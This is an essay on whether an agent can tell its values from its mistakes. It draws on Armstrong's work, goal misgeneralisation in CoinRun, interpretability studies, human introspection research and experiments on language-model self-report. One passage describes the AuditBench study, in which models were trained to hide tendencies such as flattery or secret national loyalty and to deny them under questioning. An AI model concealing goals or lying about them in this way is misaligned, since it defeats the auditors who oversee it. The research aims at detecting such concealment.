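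One can also move the boundaries between modules. If the action selector is expanded to contain nearly all of the calculation, the belief and preference modules only pass information along. This is almost exactly the indifferent planner, applied to code instead of behaviour. If the preference module is expanded instead, the action selector only has to pick the highest number, as the greedy planner does. Armstrong points out that the first labelling is simpler than the sensible one, because it does not have to specify where each module ends.

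Armstrong's remedy is to add *structural assumptions*, which state what a module must be like to count as a belief, a preference or a bias. For example, preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs. In program A, the risk figure changes with every sign, while the 18 may stay the same for years, so this assumption restores the ordinary labels. It has exceptions, since a person's belief that fire burns hardly ever changes, while her wish for lunch comes and goes daily. Armstrong hopes that a few such assumptions will be enough together. He also describes a pessimistic case, in which human beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them. In either case, somebody has to supply the assumptions, because observation cannot go beyond the white-box level.

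### Editing the reward

Code is most informative when a program keeps its reward function in one place, where someone can change it. Suppose the agent has a table that gives a number to each destination and each kind of road, and a search routine that uses the table to pick the route with the highest total. If someone moves the highest number from the agent's usual town to a village it has never visited, the agent plans a good route to the village, and it replans if the numbers change again. It still avoids tunnels and misreads the same signs as before.

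Here anyone can run one planner on as many reward functions as they like, and the results are far more informative than the single policy Maya's observer had to study. They rule out the indifferent planner, which would return the same policy whatever the table contained. The greedy account can still describe the results, but only awkwardly. Its reward function gives a separate number to every action in every situation, so a defender would have to say that changing one entry in the table changed thousands of rewards at once, even though the program contains no list of those rewards.

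The test assumes that an agent's values are in the part of it that its planning serves, so that changing this part gives the agent new goals without changing its skills or mistakes. This assumption is weaker than the usual ones in economics because it doesn't require the agent to be rational or well informed. It is also close to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. Someone who had watched the agent replan twenty times and still doubted that the table held its values would have to explain what else valuing could be.

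But the assumption does rule something out. Suppose the numbers in the table measure how much the agent loathes each outcome, and the search routine looks for the outcome the agent loathes most. This account predicts the result of every edit just as well, so the twin with the opposite values also passes the test. We can exclude that twin only by assuming that planning serves values instead of thwarting them.

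Things other than values can also pass this test. If an agent wants to reach a market and someone alters its map to show the market in the village, it will replan just as smoothly. To tell the map from the reward table, one could let the agent look around and see whether it corrects only the map. But this again assumes that beliefs respond to evidence in a way that values don't. A satnav also replans whenever a driver enters a new address, though few people would say that it values the address.

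The test is less informative about the 18 minutes than about the destination. Setting the 18 to zero in any of programs A, B and C makes the agent take the tunnel whenever 20 + 40q is less than t. The edit shows that the constant affects the agent's choice, but whether the constant is an error depends on what the surrounding part of the program is for, which is again the question of labels.

The agent also has no special advantage in carrying out the test, since anybody with a copy of the program can make the same edits. An outsider may even do it better, because an agent that has changed its own reward table will judge the outcome by the new table. It would be wiser for the agent to experiment on a copy of itself.

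### Whether the preferences are in the code at all

The test doesn't work on an agent that has no reward table to edit. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* raised this possibility as an objection to labelling modules at all. An algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers compute. Another reader replied that every model is in some onlooker's head, even the decision about where a black box begins and ends, so this is not a special problem for preferences. Armstrong agreed that preferences are an interpretation of a robot, but thought they might still prove to be a natural abstraction once people had worked out what they meant by the term.

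Someone can change a variable that the program uses and see what happens, but changing f would only alter what onlookers think. The answer that everything is a model ignores this difference. The commenter also noted that a program could calculate its "preferences" and immediately delete them. The edit test handles this case correctly, because changing a number that the program is about to delete has no effect. If the objection is right about some agent, reading its own code will give that agent a, b, c and d, but it will have to choose f as an outsider would.

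A related exchange concerned whether the sensible modules are simply the ones that any good description would use. One reader observed that programmers make programs shorter by dividing them into reusable parts, and that the boundaries add very little length. A description of a hockey match, for example, benefits from separating what each team is trying to do from how it plays, because it then needs only one small correction when the teams change ends for the second period. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that the latter seems simple to humans because they already have a theory of mind. He agreed that the question was worth testing empirically.

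The hockey example is persuasive because the same players pursue opposite targets within an hour, so describing their skill separately from their target avoids a lot of repetition. Separating the two avoids no such repetition for an agent that has always had the same goal. Its goal may be mixed up with its methods throughout its code, and a shorter version of the code would not necessarily separate them.

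### The training reward and the learned goal

A neural network learns by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and nobody has written a reward table into it for the agent to find. But if the network learned by reinforcement, its training program used a reward function to give it points for certain results. An agent that could read that program might seem to have found out what it values.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows why this inference is unsafe. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies to a coin. The only reward was for the coin, which was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It could still get past enemies, but it pursued something other than the coin it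 had been rewarded for reaching. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the problem went away with more varied training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere.

It is not even certain that the first agent wanted to reach the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run in which a standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference might mean that the standard agent cared a little about coins. According to the paper, it is plausible that the agent had merely become better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so ran into more coins by accident. We therefore can't tell from the agent's record whether the extra coins reflect a value or a skill.

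Better feedback does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to give correct answers or to give the answers that its human trainer would give. As long as the trainer makes no mistakes, both policies get the same training reward.

An agent can learn more about its values from its whole training history than from its final reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly coherent, in that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.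 Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still favoured features of their first target after a second stage that no longer rewarded those features, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final scores considerably. An agent that knew only its latest reward would therefore often describe its preferences wrongly.

Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices in new mazes well when they had the full training history. But they were predicting the agents' policy, and treating the scores as values requires assuming that the agents are noisily rational.

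### Looking for goals inside a network

The remaining possibility is to look for the goal in the network itself. A network is like the program with random strings for names, but it isn't even divided into functions and lines. Anyone studying it has to decide which groups of numbers stand for which variables. Whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on this choice, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes explicit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the translation from numbers to variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm fits any network perfectly. Its experiments found a nearly perfect fit even for networks with random weights. In such cases the translation does the computation attributed to the network, much as the action selector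 contained the whole agent when the other modules were conduits.

Restricting the translation helps, but more than one answer may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that a single algorithm could fit it in several places.

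Researchers have nevertheless made some progress in separating a network's mistakes from its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. A second, much smaller network used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a map of where the model seemed to place itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. These look like the errors of an agent that is trying to reach the goal but is mistaken about where things are.

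That figure probably overstates how well the method works. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some wrong moves would look correct even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also agreed with the real grid more often than with the reconstructed one, which suggests that the reconstruction missed part of what the model was using. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred map into single locations. The analysis also assumes that the model's aim is to reach the goal square, as the study of tennis players assumed that servers want to win.

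The same method is less useful when the goal is in doubt. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. It may attach some value to keys, or it may value only the goal square and mistakenly expect the key to be useful. The reconstructed maps cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they show where things are but not what purpose the model assigns to them.

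Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came closer to an edit-and-replan test. They gave a language model lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for an internal signal of which task it was about to do. They found one in the output of 122 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began a task, they could turn the signal into a correct description of the task about 90% of the time. They also recorded the signal while the model was writing Python and inserted it into a model writing C++, which then carried out the same task in C++, with different code, in up to 96% of cases.

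In a further experiment, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the list of tasks. The model then did the substituted task about 94% of the time. So the network has a part that specifies what to do and a separate ability to do it in whatever language is in use, as the test requires. But the researchers changed an instruction. They argue that the model keeps rereading the list in its prompt as it writes, rather than carrying its goal along. Like the satnav's address, the task shows what the system is working towards, but not whether it values following the list.

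Experiments on robots that follow verbal commands have given similar results. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced the command with meaningless filler and found that editing a single layer of the network was enough to make the robot choose the right object again in four systems. The edit came from recordings of the same system carrying out the real command in the same scene, so it restored a goal the robot could already pursue. The experiment did not test whether an edit could override a competing command.

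An edit can also change what a network does without changing its goal. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied a common technique that adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity to push it towards a chosen answer. In the two cases they examined, the technique worked well only when the added pattern was much larger than the change that occurs naturally when the model moves between the two answers, 26 times as large in one case and 77 times in the other. Such a push may simply force the output. It therefore matters that the agent replans, because a forced output can imitate one answer but is unlikely to produce a competent route to a village that the agent has never visited.

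In all these studies, the researchers looked for goals that they themselves had set. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an investigator can find something it doesn't already know about. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a third model write many different openings for the investigated model to continue, without looking inside the network. Tools that examined or altered internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average, for models that had learned their tendency from written descriptions of it and had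 the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. There was no such gain for models that had learned from example conversations or had the stronger training, and tools that had helped with the easier models often lowered the success rate for these. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

The investigators only had to name a tendency. It would be harder to decide whether a model flatters people because it values their approval or because it misjudges what will help them. The investigators also had access that the models lacked. A language model's weights determine what it writes, but the model cannot inspect them while it runs unless someone gives it a copy and the tools to study it.

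## Regret, deliberation and other evidence from the inside

People cannot read their own code either, but they often seem to know from the inside which of their acts were mistakes. A man who snaps at a friend may immediately wish he hadn't, without consulting any record of his past behaviour. *Normative assumptions* suggests that such feelings supply part of what is missing according to the theorem. Regret here means the ordinary feeling, not the shortfall in reward that machine-learning researchers also call regret.

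A person's regret can be evidence about her reward function R or her planner p, depending on what she regrets. If she regrets an outcome, such as losing a bet, that suggests what R rewards, which is usually the opposite of what she got. If she regrets her own action, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?", she is also saying that she pursued what she wanted badly, which marks the action as an error of p. Nothing in her behaviour shows that regret works this way, so someone has to assume it. The assumption then favours decompositions (p, R) in which the regretted acts are errors.

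### What regret can settle

In one of Armstrong's examples, a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. These remarks are part of his policy, so they fit any reward function. He may want the phone and enjoy misleading people about it. But if we assume his expressions of regret are accurate, he must value the sword more.

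Even under this assumption, he might value the sword and want to lie about it, but have a planner that always does the opposite of what would serve him, so he tells the truth. Suppose he also takes every chance to improve his odds of getting the sword. A planner that always worked against him would make him avoid the sword. To keep this odd account, we would need a planner that works for him when he acts but against him when he speaks. The ordinary account is simpler, so a preference for simplicity can now help us choose between them.

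A man who loathed the sword could not truthfully regret missing it, so the regret assumption rules out the twin with the opposite values. Experiments, source code and edits to a reward table did not rule it out.

It is hard to know when regret is accurate. What the man says may be unreliable if he is talking to the aunt who chose the phone. Armstrong accepts that context matters in complicated ways, but each exception makes the assumption longer and reduces the role of simplicity. A reader of his essay imagined someone who regrets every choice, whose regret would reveal nothing. Maya's regrets are both about her own actions, but they conflict. When the alarm rings at six, she regrets having set it, and at nine she regrets having switched it off.

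### A forced trip through the tunnel

On split A, the tunnel agent dislikes being in a tunnel as much as it dislikes 18 minutes of travel, and on split B it adds 0.45 to every risk it reads. Suppose roadworks close the detour one day, so the agent has to take the tunnel. The sign shows a risk of 0.1, and the tunnel turns out to be open.

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Journey it expected | 24 minutes | 42 minutes |
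| Journey it had | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Unpleasantness of the tunnel, in minutes of travel | 18 | 0 |
| Natural remark afterwards | "Quick, but horrible" | "I was wrong to worry" |

The two splits predict the same choice of route but different experiences. If the agent felt uncomfortable throughout an easy journey, that favours split A. If it felt fine and was surprised to arrive so soon, that favours split B. Only the agent has the experience, though an outsider can hear about it afterwards.

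The agent could still misread the experience. Someone who correctly believed that the risk was 0.1 would also be a little relieved to find the tunnel open. That relief is about the outcome, whereas "I was wrong to worry" is a judgement about the estimate. A single journey provides little evidence for that judgement, because the tunnel is open nine times out of ten on either split. Over many trips at this risk, an agent described by split B would find that its journeys took an average of 18 minutes less than it expected.

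Discomfort is ambiguous too. An agent that thinks it has a 55% chance of getting stuck in a tunnel may dread the journey, and so seem to dislike tunnels when it is only misjudging the risk. Telling it that the road ahead is clear would help distinguish the two, because dread about a delay would stop while dread of the tunnel itself would continue.

Even if it continues, the agent still has to decide whether avoiding this feeling is one of its values. Some people who are afraid of flying see the fear as a good reason to take the train, while others take a course to get rid of it and regard every flight they avoided as a mistake. An agent with the second attitude would count the 18 minutes among its errors, even though it did feel the discomfort on every trip. The agent could learn what caused its feelings by paying closer attention to them, but not which of these attitudes is correct.

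### Deliberation and irrelevant influences

Someone who is unsure whether an act was a mistake can also think it over. According to *Normative assumptions*, much of this thinking depends on a theory of which factors are irrelevant to a choice. For example, people call it irrational to offer more for an object after hearing a high random number, because they think the number is irrelevant. Nobody sees an inconsistency in preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is relevant to appetite.

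The essay shows how this judgement can change while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers pay more. This looks less like a bias than the effect of the random number did. If the exchange is also broadcast to the public, the same difference in price looks perfectly reasonable. In each case, something unconnected with the product has changed what someone will pay for it. We excuse the influence when it involves emotions or reputation, which we already regard as important. A reader of the essay similarly argued that people who lose money by going round in a circle of trades are irrational only if they don't enjoy the trading.

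Armstrong adds that people like to explain themselves by a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, and tend to dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without changing who they are. When the tunnel agent deliberates, it can attribute the 18 minutes to a general dislike of confined spaces, and treat them as part of its values, if it also avoids lifts, cellars and crowded rooms. If it avoids only tunnels, it will probably dismiss the 18 minutes as a quirk, even though its choices and feelings at the tunnel could be identical in both cases. Armstrong acknowledges that other people and other cultures might explain the same conduct differently.

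### How much information is missing

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the theorem as the claim that a person's complete policy contains less information than her biases and preferences together. Armstrong (2021) calculates how much information is missing in a small case in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*.

A buyer bids for chocolate in an auction designed so that bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Before each sale, the announcer says either 60 or 0, chosen at random, and then calls the chocolate "sweet" if it is milk chocolate and "sour" if it is dark. For milk chocolate, she bids €50 after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, she bids €40 after hearing 60 and €20 after hearing 0.

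The obvious explanation is that she values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and that the random number moves her bid by €10. But she might enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard, in which case the €10 buys her something she values. She might also prefer dark chocolate. If she values dark at €40 and milk at €30, but "sweet" adds €10 to her bid and "sour" takes €10 off, she will make the same bids. The effect of the words could be a bias too, or they might really change how much she enjoys the chocolate. That makes six decompositions:

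| Chocolate she prefers | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | bias | none |
| Milk | value | none |
| Dark | bias | bias |
| Dark | value | bias |
| Dark | bias | value |
| Dark | value | value |

Choosing one row out of six requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Regret could provide all of it. If the buyer says that the number shouldn't have affected her, she supplies one bit, which leaves three rows. If she adds that the words swayed her and shouldn't have, only the third row remains.

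This calculation assumes her reports are always right. If a yes-or-no report is wrong one time in ten, it carries only about half a bit of information. Comparing her reports with her bids couldn't reveal that error rate, because all six rows predict the same bids.

An experimenter might let the buyer choose the number herself. If she enjoys matching her bid to it, she should choose 0 and get that pleasure at a low price. If she knows that numbers bias her, she should choose her own valuation, so that the number doesn't move her bid. Armstrong replies that this test looks decisive only because we already assume, for example, that people want money and are fairly good at keeping it. He thinks those assumptions are true of people, but they still have to come from somewhere other than the bids.

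*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that for an AI that already understood human concepts, a short instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true might be nearly enough to separate human values from errors. "Treat your regrets about your actions as roughly right" is just as short. In reply to a critic, Armstrong estimated how much information is needed in general. If n programs produce the agent's policy and are no longer than the sensible account of it, log₂ n extra bits will pick out the sensible one. If that account is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy, even rough evidence from within, such as regret, could be enough. However, "Treat your regrets about your actions as always wrong" is also short, and it would pick out a different program.

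### People's explanations of their own choices

Experiments can help determine whether people's reports about themselves are accurate. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause and mistake this inference for observing their own minds.

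In the best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' estimates. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgments. For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports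 correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, but observers' estimates did slightly better, at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, participants' reports correlated −0.31 with the actual effects but 0.89 with observers' estimates. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that accurate reports don't show self-awareness if an outsider can do as well from a brief description.

Another of their studies shows how a person could acquire a false belief about her own values. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was either friendly or cold. Most who saw the friendly version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group said his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson think that disliking him had made them like those traits less. If so, a student who asked herself why she disliked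 him would have found that she disliked his accent, without realizing that his coldness had made her dislike it.

Regret is also weak evidence because it depends on remembering what one wanted before. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them tended to change their minds, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Similarly, the forced trip might cure the tunnel agent of a real dislike. If the agent then forgot the dislike, it would say that it had been wrong to worry, and a change in its values would look like a corrected error.

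Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and something other than position may have mattered more to their choice. They also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect, and that the comparison with observers confounds the test. Participants whose answers matched the observers' didn't need introspection to give them, but they may still have used it. A 1978 reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

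*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the weave of the stockings and settled on the last pair, without knowing that its position influenced her. This defends introspection, but it doesn't help much with separating values from errors. To know whether she chose the stockings for their quality or because of a bias, she needs to know what influenced her.

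### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show that a particular person's explanation of a choice was wrong in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

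Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Even when the researchers counted everything participants said in later interviews, the detection rate was at most 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not raise it. The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Participants sometimes cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. At other times their reasons fitted only the original choice, as when one participant praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling.

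The researchers call this *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which the group thought had been cited often but had led to no lasting programme of experiments. The same group later repeated the trick with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

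These results show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, but not that they usually do. The participants had little at stake, and somebody who forgets which of two strangers she found prettier may still remember which job she wanted. But the false reasons were very similar to the true ones. If "I avoid tunnels because I dislike them" feels the same to the agent whether or not it is true, the agent's confidence in it is no reason to prefer split A.

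### Evidence that people do know

More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, either between two rental homes or between two films, with options that differed on nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models of decision-making to the choices. On average, a person's reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films.

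Around half of the people choosing homes used only one feature, which made a perfect score easy, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Morris and colleagues also found that only 40% of people weighed all the features the way earlier researchers had assumed everyone did, so those researchers may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

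To test for privileged access, the researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants. This is the best evidence here that people know something about their choices from the inside, and in this respect an agent can do better than a well-informed human observer.

But the participants' estimates were scored against weights that a computer had calculated from their choices. They estimated those weights better than other people did, though they could not have beaten an observer who did the same calculation. The tunnel agent would get a perfect score by reporting that a tunnel counts for 18 minutes in its decisions, whether those minutes come from a dislike or a mistake.

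Better introspection might not change this. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses whether people miss some of their own mental processes only because they aren't paying attention to them, and proposes testing whether training makes the weights people report giving to different factors match their choices more closely. If it did, people might notice influences they had overlooked, such as the tendency to like things merely because they are familiar. They would still have to decide whether that tendency is a bias or a taste.

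### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we know our own minds largely as we know other people's. On his view, we are directly aware of sensations, mental images and inner speech, but we find out what we believe, want or have decided by interpreting them, together with our behaviour and circumstances. We do this so quickly that it feels like direct awareness. This view would predict choice blindness, since a person holding the wrong photograph would interpret the evidence in front of her. The tunnel agent might infer that it dislikes tunnels from a tightness in its chest, much as a passenger might infer it from the agent's face. The agent would have more evidence than the passenger but would use the same fallible theory of minds.

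Defenders of direct access, including the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, think that people have a separate way of detecting their current beliefs and desires. They can accept that people often explain their behaviour wrongly, because explaining an act is a different task from noticing what they want. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that a person knows more than any observer about her own emotions, evaluations and plans, but they dispute her account of what caused them.

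But even reports of current feelings can be doubtful. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people who were afraid of snakes saw pictures of them while hearing a calm heartbeat they believed was their own. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake, but reported being just as frightened. Perhaps they didn't notice that their fear had shrunk, or perhaps they were as afraid as before but more willing to approach.

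The evidence for direct knowledge of present feelings is stronger than the evidence for direct knowledge of causes, and the tunnel agent needs both kinds of knowledge. "I want to get out of here" describes a present desire, and the agent may well be right about it. But split A is the claim that a desire of this kind produced the 18 minutes in the agent's earlier choices. The agent could feel that desire in every tunnel and still have chosen the detour because it misread the sign.

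### When the verdict itself can shift

Even an agent that knew exactly what caused its choices would still have to sort the causes into values and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They cite a 1983 survey study that connected such effects with a norm of even-handedness. For example, someone who has just claimed a right for her own side may feel obliged to grant it to the other side, which she might not have done if that question had come first. One could call this an error, because the order of the questions shouldn't matter, or say that she values fairness and the first question reminded her of it.

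Asking her which answer she stands by might help, but *Normative assumptions* points out that her reply is just another judgement, which may be no more reliable than the first. If people mislead themselves about their values, they can also mislead themselves about when they are being honest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply adopt a person's own assessment of her rationality, because she might have given a different one after a different history. Even if she reports her present verdict accurately, a slightly different conversation could have led her to the opposite verdict, which she would have reported just as accurately.

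## What language models can report about their own choices

Psychologists who test introspection seldom know what their participants really value. With a language model, researchers can train in particular preferences, then ask the model about them in a new conversation where it can't see its earlier choices. They can give an outside observer the same evidence. They can also alter the model's internal activity and check whether its reports change. These experiments come closer than any on people to measuring whether an agent knows its own values better than an observer does.

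### Predicting oneself

The simplest comparison is between a model and a second model trained to predict the first one's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model on new examples) to teach a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. A typical question described a prompt and asked whether the model's answer would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the option that brought more wealth. The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first, and tested both on unfamiliar sets of prompts. If the first model had only learned from its examples, the second should have done just as well.

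Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, and its predictions stopped improving after about 10,000 examples of that behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. In a further experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without asking it anything about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

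Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its answer may work out the answer internally and then pick out the letter. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. The models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when asked whether hints or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Many people would call giving way under pressure an error, and the outside model predicted it at least as well as Llama did.

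The advantage may also depend on training. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that Binder's models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language and tested whether each model's answers matched its own internal predictions better than they matched other models' predictions. Most of the apparent advantage of self-report was explained by similar models making similar predictions.

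Even where the model has a real advantage, it is an advantage in predicting its policy π, meaning what it would do. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with a copy of Llama can run it to find out whether its answer would be odd or even. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already knows all such answers.

### Reporting preferences learned from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about something closer to values. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats, which differ in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. A program gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each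 character, without including the weights in the training examples.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and to say how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with the weights that the researchers had estimated from the models' choices. The models couldn't have guessed these weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Without the fine-tuning, the models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights.

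Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about 100 new characters whose tastes the researchers had not taught the models. For these characters, the models relied on their own assumptions, such as what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' study did only slightly better.

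Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, much as a reader comes to know a character in a novel. It is also debatable whether the preferences of a role belong to the model playing it.

The models didn't know more than an outsider could have known. Anyone with the file of 5,000 training choices could estimate the weights statistically, probably more accurately than the models reported them. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts that nobody could derive from the model's training data, which excludes the weights. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard, under which a model has strict privileged access only to what an observer of its inputs and outputs cannot reliably recover. The weights don't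 meet this standard either, since the researchers recovered them from the models' inputs and outputs. But the models may have reached the same numbers in a different way, without consulting any record of their choices.

### Where a report comes from

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) went on to ask how such reports arise. They call a report *faithful* if it matches how the model actually chooses, and *grounded* if the process it describes causes the report. For example, if a model had memorised the sentence "I prefer quiet washing machines", its report might be faithful, but it would be ungrounded if the model would have said the same after coming to prefer noisy ones.

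The researchers repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose inner workings can be inspected. They again used 100 fictitious characters with random linear preferences, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. The model was taught a list p of five weights for each character. The researchers estimated the weights it used, p̂, from its choices, and took the weights it reported, p̃, from its answers. They call the correlation between p̂ and p *decision performance*, and measure faithfulness by the correlation between p̂ and p̃.

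Researchers saved copies of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, as it trained. After 1,000 steps its decision performance was already 0.82, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for most of that time, the model could act on preferences it couldn't correctly describe.

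This pattern does not always hold. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices, but their reports never became faithful. The 32-billion-parameter model's reports were fairly accurate throughout when it could reason in writing before answering, though the researchers tried this on only one training run. Of two models in Google's Gemma 4 family, only the larger ever reported its preferences well, and its faithfulness either rose together with its decision performance or stayed low.

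To find out what had changed between the two saved copies, the researchers looked at where each one stored its preferences. The model processes text through 64 layers in sequence, and fine-tuning had added a small set of adjustable weights to each layer. The researchers removed these added weights a few layers at a time and found that the faithful copy stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for the parts of the model that produce descriptions to use it.

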